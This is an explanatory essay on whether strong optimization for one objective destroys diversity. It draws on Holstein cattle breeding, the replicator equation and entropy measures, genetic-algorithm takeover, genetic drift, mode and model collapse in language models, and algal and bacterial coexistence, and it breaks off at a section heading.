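# Does strong optimization for a single objective destroy diversity?

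## What is being optimized, and which diversity is at stake

Optimizing for a single objective means repeatedly favouring whatever scores best on one measure. Dairy breeders do it when they choose the bulls whose daughters give the most milk. Engineers do it with evolutionary algorithms, programs that keep the better designs from each round and vary them to make the next. AI developers do it when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers in all three fields have reported that diversity shrinks as scores rise.

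The Holstein, the black-and-white cow behind most American milk, is a well-documented case. An American dairy cow gave about 5,300 pounds of milk in 1950, and the average Holstein now gives more than 23,000, according to Scientific American's *From Two Bulls, Nine Million Dairy Cows*. Better management explains part of the rise, but the biggest change was in breeding. Over the same decades, most male lines died out. About 1,800 bulls were represented in the population in the early 1950s. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages* (2015) traced the paternal ancestry of 62,897 North American bulls and found that three male lines remained by the 2010s, with 51.06%, 48.78% and 0.16% of the bulls.

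But a male line is only the chain from father to son. Penn State's *Recovering lost genetic diversity in Holsteins is focus of professors' research* points out that thousands of other bulls from the 1960s still have descendants through their daughters. The count of male lines therefore overstates the loss of diversity in the rest of the genome, which also narrowed but comes from many more ancestors. Artificial insemination added to the effect of selection by letting one popular bull father tens of thousands of calves.

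In cattle breeding, strong optimization for a single objective destroyed diversity, possibly because of something particular to cattle breeding. Whether it does so as a rule depends on what the process optimizes and which kind of diversity one counts.

### A herd and a model as distributions

The objective is the single number that an optimization process pushes up. Biologists call it fitness, and people who work on reinforcement learning call it reward. One number can combine several goals. Breeders now rank Holstein bulls mainly by "lifetime net merit", an estimate of the money a bull's offspring will bring in, based on their health and the volume, fat and protein of their milk. This is still a single objective because it puts every bull in one order. Selection pressure is how strongly the process favours better-scoring variants over worse ones at each step. A breeder who uses only the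 top ten bulls applies much more of it than one who uses the top half.

The variants present at one time make up the population, which can be described by each variant's share, such as the share of a herd that belongs to each male line. In a trained model, the counterpart of the population is the policy, the probability distribution from which the model draws its outputs. If a language model is asked the same question a thousand times, each distinct answer makes up some share of the total.

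This is more than a loose likeness. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, writes $q_i$ for the share of variant $i$ and $w_i$ for its relative fitness, meaning its growth divided by the average growth. After one round of selection the share is $q_i' = w_i q_i$, so it has changed by

$$\Delta q_i = q_i(w_i - 1).$$

Variants gain share when they do better than average and lose it when they do worse. The same rule holds for a simple policy, a softmax distribution trained by natural gradient ascent. A softmax turns a list of adjustable scores into probabilities, and natural gradient ascent measures each step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the scores. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the rate at which each probability $p_i$ changes, which is $p_i(r_i - \bar{r})$, where $r_i$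 is the variant's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. Ordinary gradient ascent follows a distorted version of it, but probability still concentrates on the best-rewarded variants.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed this kind of reweighting in small language models that they trained from scratch. The training text included solved maths problems in several formats. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In one run, the model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another. Within a single pass through the training questions, it switched almost entirely to the second format, which was usually the more accurate one for models of that size. When the team doubled the amount of the other format in the original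 training text, the model settled on that format instead and ended up less accurate. Reinforcement learning made one format dominant both times, but which one depended partly on the model's starting point.

The comparison between herds and models has limits. Frank presents his law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't guarantee that breeding and training have the same outcome. When the last bull of a line dies without sons, the line's share is zero and selection can't bring it back. The softmax probability of a model's answer never quite reaches zero, though it can get so small that nobody will ever see that answer. A model also produces all its answers from the same parameters, so making one answer more likely can change the probabilities of unrelated answers.

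### Measures of variety

The crudest measure of a population's diversity is the number of types in it. A population of four types with shares 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a diversity of four by this measure. The count can mislead badly because it ignores the shares. Leinster (2020) notes in *Entropy and Diversity* that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human.

Entropy takes the shares into account. It measures how evenly they spread:

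$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.230 + 0.322 + 0.361 + 0.367 = 1.28.$$

The entropy of 1.28 is easier to interpret if we take its exponential, $e^{1.28} = 3.60$. This is the effective number of types: the population has the same entropy as one with 3.6 equally common types would have. A third measure is the chance that two random draws differ in type. The chance that they match is $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30$, so the chance that they differ is 0.70.

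| Shares | Types present | Entropy | Effective number | Chance two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4 | 1.28 | 3.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.06 |

By the same arithmetic the three Holstein male lines amount to 2.02 effective lines.

These measures can disagree about which of two populations is more diverse. Leinster compares a bird community of four species, one of them dominant, with a community of three equally common species. The first is more diverse by species count, but the second is more diverse by measures that give more weight to common species. He treats neither view as the correct one, since people have different reasons for asking. Selection also doesn't have to lower these numbers at every step. If the rarest type in the worked example grows twice as fast as the rest,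 the shares after one round are about 0.18, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.36, and the effective number rises to 3.83. It falls later, once that type has overtaken the others, so a measurement taken early in a run can mislead.

The measures so far do not account for how different the types are from one another. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) distinguishes the number of types (variety), the evenness of their shares (balance) and how unlike they are (disparity). Engineers often care most about disparity. Ulrich and Thiele (2011), in *Maximizing Population Diversity in Single-Objective Optimization*, treat diversity as the coverage of a space, so a duplicate adds nothing. Their measure converts the distance $d$ between two designs into a similarity $m = e^{-\theta d}$, where $\theta$ sets the scale. For a set of two designs, the measure equals $2/(1+m)$, which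 is 1 if they are identical and approaches 2 as the distance between them grows. Behavioural coverage applies the same idea to what variants do. It divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as the different gaits of a walking robot, and counts the cells that at least one variant fills. Two robots with different code but the same gait therefore fill only one cell.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, is a useful test of variety in a model that solves problems. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@16 of nearly 1, while the second's is still 0.5. In the run that Zhao and colleagues started from a mixture of three formats, pass@1 rose during training while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

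Variety of words is a poor guide to variety of ideas. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt. On story prompts, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 in the base model, before any fine-tuning, to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version, while the average distance in meaning between the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told much the same story in many different words, yet an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

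A model can vary its wording without varying its ideas, since a synonym changes the text but not the plot. The relationship between the two also isn't fixed. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning nearly triples how strongly variety of meaning responds to entropy at the level of single tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A fall in a policy's entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in its range of ideas.

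The opposite split can also occur in programming tasks. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference tuning, which trains a model on judgments about which of two answers is better, reduced the variety of words and syntax but raised the variety of meaning among valid programs. The tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive, but the models wrote enough additional ones to increase the overall variety of meaning. The measured loss of diversity depends heavily on whether wrong answers count. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. On a test of instruction following, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On one coding test, under 10% remained, so most of what that model had lost was mistakes.

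### Three separate losses

One kind of diversity loss is a drop in the number of types within a single population or model, as with the Holstein male lines and the answer formats in Zhao and colleagues' paper. When a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of many acceptable answers, this is usually called mode collapse.

Strong optimization can reduce *the variety of routes explored during a search*. This is separate from the variety of the final results, since a search may end with one design after trying thousands of different ones, or because it stopped trying alternatives early. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that as training drives a language model's entropy towards zero (entropy collapse), the model tries fewer lines of reasoning and may settle on a mediocre one. They trained a maths model with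 and without an extra term that rewards entropy whenever it drops below its starting level. With the term, accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run, which had risen fast and then flattened. Higher entropy did not always accompany higher accuracy, though. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to +0.63.

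Diversity can fall when separate users, farms or models become more similar to each other. Ecologists distinguish the diversity within each site (alpha) from the differences between sites (beta), and multiply the two to get the total (gamma). If ten farms each grow a different single variety of wheat, alpha is 1 and beta is 10. If all ten grow the same even mixture of ten varieties, alpha is 10 and beta is 1. The total is 10 either way, but a farmer looking at one field would see one variety in the first case and ten in the second. Monoculture, the use of one variety, method or model across a whole area or group of users, reduces both alpha and beta to 1.

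*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) drew this distinction for language models and reported both repetition within single models and strong similarity between models from different developers. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker than it first appeared. The paper treated a textual similarity score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt pass 0.8 even when they express different ideas. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts, so it was unclear whether people's answers would have been more varied.

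In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids similarity scores by asking for one-word answers. When 105 models were asked to name a tree, 95% of their answers were "oak". When they were asked for any word at all, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". In the 14 categories with full human data, and with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. The gap is wide, but the comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

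### The strong claim and the conditional claim

The strong claim is that hard optimization for one objective always destroys diversity, so that with enough selection pressure and time only one type is left, whether the variants are bulls, bridge designs or answers to a maths problem. The conditional claim is that this happens only under certain conditions, and that several types can otherwise survive equally hard optimization. "Destroys" here means that the process does not bring lost types back if it keeps running. Penn State geneticists have bred calves from two lost Holstein lines, but they used frozen semen from an archive, so breeding within the herd did not restore those lines.

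A narrow population at the end of an optimization process is not enough to support either claim, because something else may have narrowed it. Parikh tested one open model at each stage of its training. The entropy of its answers fell from 3.19 to 1.35 during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and only from 1.15 to 1.09 during the final stage of reinforcement learning. Part of the early drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all, but the reward is unlikely to have caused most of the rest.

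One clear counterexample would refute the strong claim, but people will often disagree about what counts as clear. Ulrich and Thiele's algorithm accepts any design above a set standard of quality, then spreads the accepted designs as widely as it can. It kept far more structural variety than standard evolutionary algorithms while still producing good designs. A defender of the strong claim can reply that the algorithm was optimizing for two goals, quality and spread, rather than one. The same reply can be made to Zhao and colleagues, who preserved some of the losing formats, at about the same pass@1, by strengthening the KL regularization, a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting policy. The conditional claim, by contrast, fits any result unless its supporters can name the conditions before they see the result.

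## How selection and chance reduce a population to one type

The strong claim has some mathematical support. When several types compete and each has a fixed fitness, selection drives the share of every type except the fittest towards zero. The proof applies to an idealized AI policy as well as to a herd. Chance can also leave a population with a single type, even without selection.

### Selection with fixed fitness

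Suppose a population contains $n_i$ individuals of type $i$, and this type multiplies at a constant rate $f_i$, so that $dn_i/d\tau = f_i n_i$. Here $\tau$ is time, and fitness is a growth rate instead of the growth ratio in Frank's formula. Write $p_i$ for the type's share of the population and $\bar f = \sum_i p_i f_i$ for the average fitness. The whole population grows at the rate $\bar f$, so a type's share grows at the difference between its own rate and the average:

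$$\frac{dp_i}{d\tau} = p_i(f_i - \bar f).$$

This is the replicator equation again. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 to model natural selection, as *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) recounts. With fixed fitness it has an exact solution. Each type grows exponentially, and dividing by the total gives

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{\tau f_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{\tau f_j}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(\tau) \propto p(0)\,e^{\tau f}.$$

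Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the starting distribution. The ratio between two types changes by a factor of $e^{\tau(f_i - f_j)}$, so even a tiny advantage compounds until the better type makes up almost the whole population. Stronger selection multiplies the differences in fitness, which in this model changes only how fast the population reaches the same end state. If the differences double, the population passes through the same states in half the time.

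The four types from the worked example, here called A, B, C and D, have shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If their fitness values are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the rarest type is the fittest and the most common is the least fit.

| $\tau$ | A | B | C | D | Mean fitness | Variance in fitness | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.093 | 3.60 |
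| 1 | 0.156 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 0.280 | 0.607 | 0.098 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.360 | 0.243 | 0.178 | 0.701 | 0.088 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.479 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.880 | 0.033 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.419 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.952 | 0.005 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 0.787 | 0.213 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.979 | 0.002 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 0.987 | 0.013 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.999 | <0.001 | 1.07 |

The two weak types disappear quickly. B lasts much longer because it is only 0.1 behind A, and A doesn't reach 99% until $\tau$ is about 53. B is the most common type from about $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 6.9$, so anyone who stopped the process at $\tau = 5$ would wrongly name B as the winner.

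When there are many types, the speed at which diversity falls depends on how many of them are nearly as fit as the best. Liu (2026) derives this rate in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* for a population that starts with equal shares. If the number of types within a distance $g$ of the top fitness grows as $g^\kappa$, the effective number of types falls with time $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-\kappa}$. Doubling the time therefore halves the effective number when $\kappa = 1$ and cuts it to a quarter when $\kappa = 2$, because fewer types are close to the top in the second case.

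Two types that tie exactly for the top fitness keep their starting ratio however long selection runs. Diversity can even increase. If a poor type holds 98% of a population and two equally good types hold 1% each, selection removes the poor type and leaves the other two at 50% each. The effective number of types rises from 1.12 to 2 because the population is more evenly spread.

### Fitness gains and entropy

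The replicator equation also gives the rate at which the average improves. Multiply each type's change in share by its fitness and add up:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{d\tau} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i(f_i - \bar f) = \sum_i p_i f_i^2 - \bar f^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which is a simple form of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A population improves only while it contains both better and worse types, and it improves by losing the worse ones. Selection therefore uses up the variation that drives it. In the example, mean fitness at first rises at 0.093 per unit of time. By $\tau = 10$ the population has made 90% of its possible gain and the rate has fallen to 0.005. The variance doesn't have to fall from the start, and here it rises slightly while the two good types are still becoming common.

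Liu derives the same result for a policy that answers a single question. If each way of answering is always right or always wrong, and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the current success rate. Progress is therefore fastest at a success rate of 50%, and it is zero for a question that the model always gets wrong, because then no answer is better than the rest.

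Entropy follows a similar rule. Differentiating $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ and substituting the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\sum_i p_i(f_i - \bar f)\ln p_i = -\operatorname{Cov}(f, \ln p).$$

The covariance is positive when the fitter types are also the more common ones, so selection makes large shares larger and entropy falls. When the fitter types start rare, the covariance is negative and entropy rises, because selection first shrinks the dominant types. In the example, the covariance starts at −0.121, and the effective number rises from 3.60 to a peak of about 3.92 near $\tau = 1.4$ before falling.

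Since $\ln p$ equals $\ln p(0) + \tau f$ plus a constant that is the same for every type, the derivative also splits into two parts:

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\operatorname{Cov}(f, \ln p(0)) - \tau\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The first part depends on which types were common at the start and can have either sign. The second part is never positive and is zero at the start, so whether entropy initially rises depends only on the starting shares. A version of this covariance rule exists for algorithms that train language models.

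### The same equation in policy optimization

A softmax policy gives answer $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, where $\theta_i$ is its score. In the idealized form of natural policy gradient (natural gradient ascent applied to a policy), each score rises at the rate $f_i - \bar f$, where $f_i$ is now the answer's expected reward. Because $\bar f$ shifts all the scores equally, it cancels in the softmax. After time $\tau$, each score has effectively risen by $\tau f_i$, so the probabilities are proportional to $p_i(0)\,e^{\tau f_i}$, as in the herd.

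Mirror descent reaches the same formula in separate steps. At each step, the algorithm picks the policy that maximizes

$$\eta\sum_i p_i f_i - \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{old}}}.$$

The first term favours reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous policy, which penalizes large changes. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives $p_i \propto p_i^{\text{old}} e^{\eta f_i}$. Repeating the step $n$ times gives the exponential tilt with $\tau = n\eta$. This update is known in computer science as multiplicative weights, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that one small step of it matches a step of the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) makes the same connection for policies that store a separate score for each action.

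Liu also simulated GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models that scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same question. The resulting policies stayed within 0.0003 of an exponential tilt in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. Real training is less tidy than these simulations, which covered only a handful of strategies and left out the shared parameters that link a language model's answers.

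Ordinary gradient ascent also departs from the replicator equation. It raises each score at the rate $p_i(f_i - \bar f)$, and the extra factor $p_i$ makes the scores of common answers move faster. If two answers are equally correct, the replicator equation keeps their ratio fixed, but under ordinary gradient ascent the more common answer increases its lead for as long as worse answers remain. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that the ratios among the best answers are not conserved in this case, and its proof does not determine where they settle. Being equally correct therefore protects a rare answer less in ordinary training than in the idealized model.

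### Takeover and premature convergence

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that makes new candidates by mixing and mutating the encoded designs of earlier ones. Many genetic algorithms use tournament selection, which fills each place in the next generation by drawing $s$ candidates at random and copying the best. A larger $s$ means more selection pressure.

If the best type has a share $P$, a tournament misses it only when all $s$ draws do, which happens with probability $(1-P)^s$. The share of everything else therefore goes from $1-P$ to $(1-P)^s$ in one generation, and after $t$ generations it is $(1-P_0)^{s^t}$. Start with one copy of the best type among $n$ candidates and run until only one other candidate is left. Solving for $t$ gives

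$$t \approx \frac{\ln n + \ln(\ln n)}{\ln s}.$$

David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb published this takeover time in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991). For 1,000 candidates, it is about 13 generations with tournaments of two and about 4 with tournaments of ten. A larger population delays takeover only modestly, to about 24 generations for a million candidates with tournaments of two. The size of the advantage isn't in the formula, because the better candidate wins a tournament however small its lead. B therefore loses to A as fast as D does under tournament selection, although it would last a long time under the replicator equation.

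The formula describes only copying. A working genetic algorithm also creates new candidates, but takeover may happen before it has found a good one, a problem called premature convergence. Squillero and Tonda (2016), in *Divergence of character and premature convergence*, trace this problem to how the algorithm creates new candidates. Recombination mixes the parts of two parents, so it produces little that is new once the parents are nearly identical. Mutation usually makes small changes. If a better design differs from the dominant one in ten parts and every intermediate design scores worse, small changes are unlikely to reach it. The population is then stuck at a local optimum, a solution that scores better than its neighbours but isn't the best available.

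Squillero and Tonda describe almost all evolutionary algorithms as prone to this loss of diversity. They cite studies in which final populations often descended from a single individual, and others in which runs got stuck at local optima as the entropy of their fitness scores stopped changing or kept falling. In their view, one reason is that a single fitness function stands in for a whole environment. In nature, organisms that need different things compete less with each other, but an algorithm that designs bridges scores all its candidates on the same measure, so they all compete.

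Tournaments can also lose the best candidate by chance. If there is only one copy of that candidate, the probability that it is never drawn for a tournament is about $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the tournament size. With tournaments of two, the algorithm loses a new best candidate immediately about 14% of the time, unless the programmer sets it to always keep the top candidate.

### Loss by chance alone

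In the replicator equation, a shrinking share never reaches zero, but real populations consist of whole individuals. At $\tau = 10$ the share of D is 0.00076, which is less than one animal in a herd of 1,000. Selection makes D rare, and chance then eliminates it.

Chance can also do the whole job. In the Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift, a population has $N$ members and each member of the next generation copies a parent picked at random. The simplest version is haploid, meaning that each individual carries one copy of each gene. All types are equally fit. Let $D_t$ be the chance that two random draws from generation $t$ differ in type. Two draws from the next generation pick the same individual with probability $1/N$, and then they can't differ. Otherwise they pick two individuals with independently chosen parents, who differ with probability $D_t$. On average, then,

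$$D_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)D_t.$$

The four types in the example start with a value of 0.70. Drift is slower in larger populations. It halves the expected value to 0.35 in 69 generations in a population of 100, and in 693 generations in a population of 1,000. Tournaments of two need only 13 generations to fill a population of 1,000 with one type.

Under drift, each type's expected share stays the same across generations, and its chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. D would take over 40% of the time and A 10%. This makes it possible to tell drift from selection by comparing several separate populations. Suppose ten isolated herds start with the same four types. Selection for the same objective would tend to fill all ten with A, leaving no variety within or between herds. Drift would also leave one type in each herd, but about four herds would end with D,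 three with C, two with B and one with A, so much of the total variety would survive as differences between herds.

### Models trained on their own output

The same process can occur when AI developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves this for the simplest possible language model, which only records how often each word occurs. If each generation writes $M$ words and the next learns from nothing else, the word frequencies follow the Wright-Fisher model exactly. A word with frequency $p$ is missing from a batch with probability $(1-p)^M$. If the word is expected to appear once, it vanishes about 37% of the time, and a model that gives unseen words zero probability can never produce it again. When only a fraction $\alpha$ of the text is new, the random change in a word's frequency has a variance proportional to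 $\alpha^2$, so replacing half the text at a time cuts the rate of loss to a quarter.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this problem widely known as model collapse. It differs from mode collapse because it happens over generations of models and involves no reward. They proved that repeatedly resampling any finite list of outcomes ends with a single outcome, and that rare outcomes tend to disappear first. They then fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. When they kept none of the original text, the models' perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points, from about 34 in the model trained on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average error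 in predicting the next token, so higher is worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

Selection for likely text may have caused part of the narrowing in the experiment, alongside drift. Shumailov and colleagues generated each dataset with beam search, which favours common phrasing because it looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Riis tested drift and selection separately in a model of three-word sequences built from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Under random reuse, rare sequences disappeared and the model fell back on shorter, more generic ones. A filter that favoured text the model could easily continue kept it on full three-word sequences for longer but made the writing more repetitive.

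The most influential reply challenges the assumption that each generation's data are discarded. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories in two ways. Each new synthetic dataset either replaced the old data or was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Test error rose with every generation under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because error still rose under replacement, though more slowly, when the team enlarged the synthetic datasets to match.

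They also showed why with a simple linear model. When new data replace the old, every generation adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When new data are added to the old, each generation's data make up a smaller and smaller share of the pool, and the error that generation $i$ adds shrinks as $1/i^2$. The total then stays bounded, because the series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds about 1.64.

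But low average error doesn't guarantee diversity. In the same paper, image models trained on an accumulating set of face pictures still lost variety. Later generations varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Keeping the original data greatly slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

Part of the debate since 2025 is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe an image experiment in which error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because error had risen, and another said collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising. The second team's paper shares two authors with *Position*, so the survey isn't neutral, but its distinction between error that has risen and error that keeps rising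 is sound.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that total collapse takes longer with a larger dataset. They estimate that, with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin, so it is not a practical concern. A large dataset protects rare material much less, because material that is rare enough can vanish from a batch of any size, and they still expect some of it to disappear.

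The pessimistic results from theory mostly test whether a model keeps improving, which is stricter than testing whether its error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The error can still be bounded, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) states that accumulation prevents collapse but shows that it cannot improve performance over the generations.

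Fresh human data also matter, although *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data appear to be insufficient. By contrast, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose centre and spread each generation re-estimates from all the data so far. They prove that any fixed share of real data in the new batches is enough, even 1%, and that the share can shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly. With batches of equal size, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum of (real share in batch $t$) $/\,t$ grows without limit. A constant share meets this condition, but a share that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not. Convergence becomes very slow when most new data are synthetic, so the guarantee may have little practical value.

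Their result on variance is more relevant to diversity. If the process starts with $n$ real samples and never discards them, the expected variance stays within $2/n$ of the true value, even if all later data is synthetic. With 1,000 real samples, the expected loss is at most 0.2%. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of a Gaussian falls to zero when new synthetic data replaces the old data instead. But a Gaussian has no separate rare types to lose, so the proof can't show whether the glasses would survive.

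Developers also rarely train on everything. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites evidence that models degrade slowly when each generation learns from a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, which brings back some of the sampling loss. When many models learn from one another, the source of the data matters more than whether it is synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in a range of settings, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model learned only from stable sources.

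In the largest experiment, synthetic data helped or hurt training depending on its type. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Synthetic textbooks were worse than web text, both alone and as two-thirds of the mixture. These models went through only one round of synthetic training, and the team measured prediction error, not diversity. By late 2026 there was good evidence that keeping real data prevents runaway decline, but it was still unclear how much rare material survives many generations.

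### Assumptions behind the result

The proof that selection leaves only the best type requires each fitness $f_i$ to stay constant as the shares change. If a type does worse as it becomes common, it can lose its advantage before it takes over. A changing environment can also reverse the fitness ranking before the less fit types disappear.

It also assumes that all types compete with each other, because each has to beat the same average $\bar f$, taken over the whole population. If A and B live in separate herds and breeders select only within each herd, B never competes with A, and both survive however strong the selection is.

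Finally, the equation has no term that creates a new type or restores a lost one. Suppose A and B are the only types left, and copying errors turn A into B at a rate of 0.001 times A's share per unit of time. Selection removes B at a rate of 0.1 times A's share times B's share. The two effects balance when B makes up 1% of the population, and B stays at that level indefinitely. With ten times as many errors, B would stay at 10%. Fresh human text can similarly bring back words and ideas that earlier language models had stopped producing.

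## When selection leaves several types standing

The proof that selection leaves only the fittest type applies when fitness is constant. Ecologists have a similar principle, called competitive exclusion. If several species depend on the same scarce resource and conditions stay constant, the species that can live on the least of it displaces the rest. Experiments have confirmed this for some organisms, but in other experiments several types survived under what appeared to be a single selection pressure.

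### The species that needs least

David Tilman, an American ecologist, developed a version of the principle that makes testable predictions. Suppose a species grows at the rate $\mu R/(K+R)$, where $R$ is the concentration of the resource, $\mu$ is the species' maximum growth rate and $K$ is the concentration at which it grows half that fast. If the species also loses individuals at the rate $m$, its population holds steady when growth equals loss, which happens at

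$$R^* = \frac{Km}{\mu - m}.$$

The population grows and uses up more of the resource when the resource level is above $R^*$, and shrinks when the level is below it. When two species share the same water, the one with the lower $R^*$ keeps growing until it has reduced the resource to its own $R^*$, and at that level the other can't replace its losses.

In *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981), Tilman and two colleagues tested the rule on *Asterionella* and *Synedra*, two algae that need silicate. They measured how each species grew alone at different temperatures, then predicted that when the two grew together, *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. Both predictions were correct.

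The measured constants show why the winner changed. At 13°C, *Asterionella* had a $K$ of 2.1 micromolar and a maximum growth rate of 0.80 per day, compared with 5.0 micromolar and 0.75 per day for *Synedra*. $R^*$ is then about 1.0 for *Asterionella* and 2.5 for *Synedra*, assuming an illustrative loss rate of 0.25 per day and ignoring a threshold term in the fitted curves. At 24°C, *Asterionella* needed far more silicate, which raises its $R^*$ to about 6.1, while *Synedra*'s stays at 2.5. The model was less successful at 20°C, where the two species' requirements did not differ significantly but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture.

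Tilman's theory also predicts that exclusion should fail when two or more resources are scarce and their ratio varies from place to place. Any number of species can then coexist.

### Still flasks and shaken flasks

In an experiment published in 1998, two biologists at Oxford tested how varied conditions affect bacteria. They started populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from single cells of one type, in identical flasks of nutrient broth, then left some flasks still and shook the others. A still flask has more oxygen at the surface than in the broth below, whereas shaking makes conditions much the same throughout.

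Within three days the still flasks contained three main types with differently shaped colonies. Smooth cells, which resembled the ancestor, lived in the broth. "Wrinkly spreaders" formed a mat on the surface, and "fuzzy spreaders" lived at the bottom. This variety lasted for the ten days of the experiment, but the biologists found only smooth cells in the shaken flasks.

The biologists tested whether selection needed more time to remove the extra types. They let ten populations diversify for a week and used each to start two new ones, one still and one shaken. Over the next two weeks, the still populations stayed diverse and the shaken ones lost much of their variety. Variety recovered when they returned samples from the shaken flasks to still ones.

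The still flasks offered several niches, sets of conditions in which a type competes mainly with its own kind. The biologists also tested whether each type could spread when rare, by mixing it with about 100 times as many cells of another type. In five of the six pairings, the rare type gained ground over seven days. In the sixth, rare fuzzy spreaders did not gain ground against wrinkly spreaders. Wrinkly spreaders do well while rare because they get the oxygen at the surface, but once common, their mat becomes too heavy and sinks.

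Colony shape is a coarse measure, so the shaken flasks may have contained variety that nobody saw. Shaking also doesn't always leave a single niche. In a later experiment, the same species evolved into several coexisting types in well-mixed flasks that contained many nutrients.

### A single sugar for 60,000 generations

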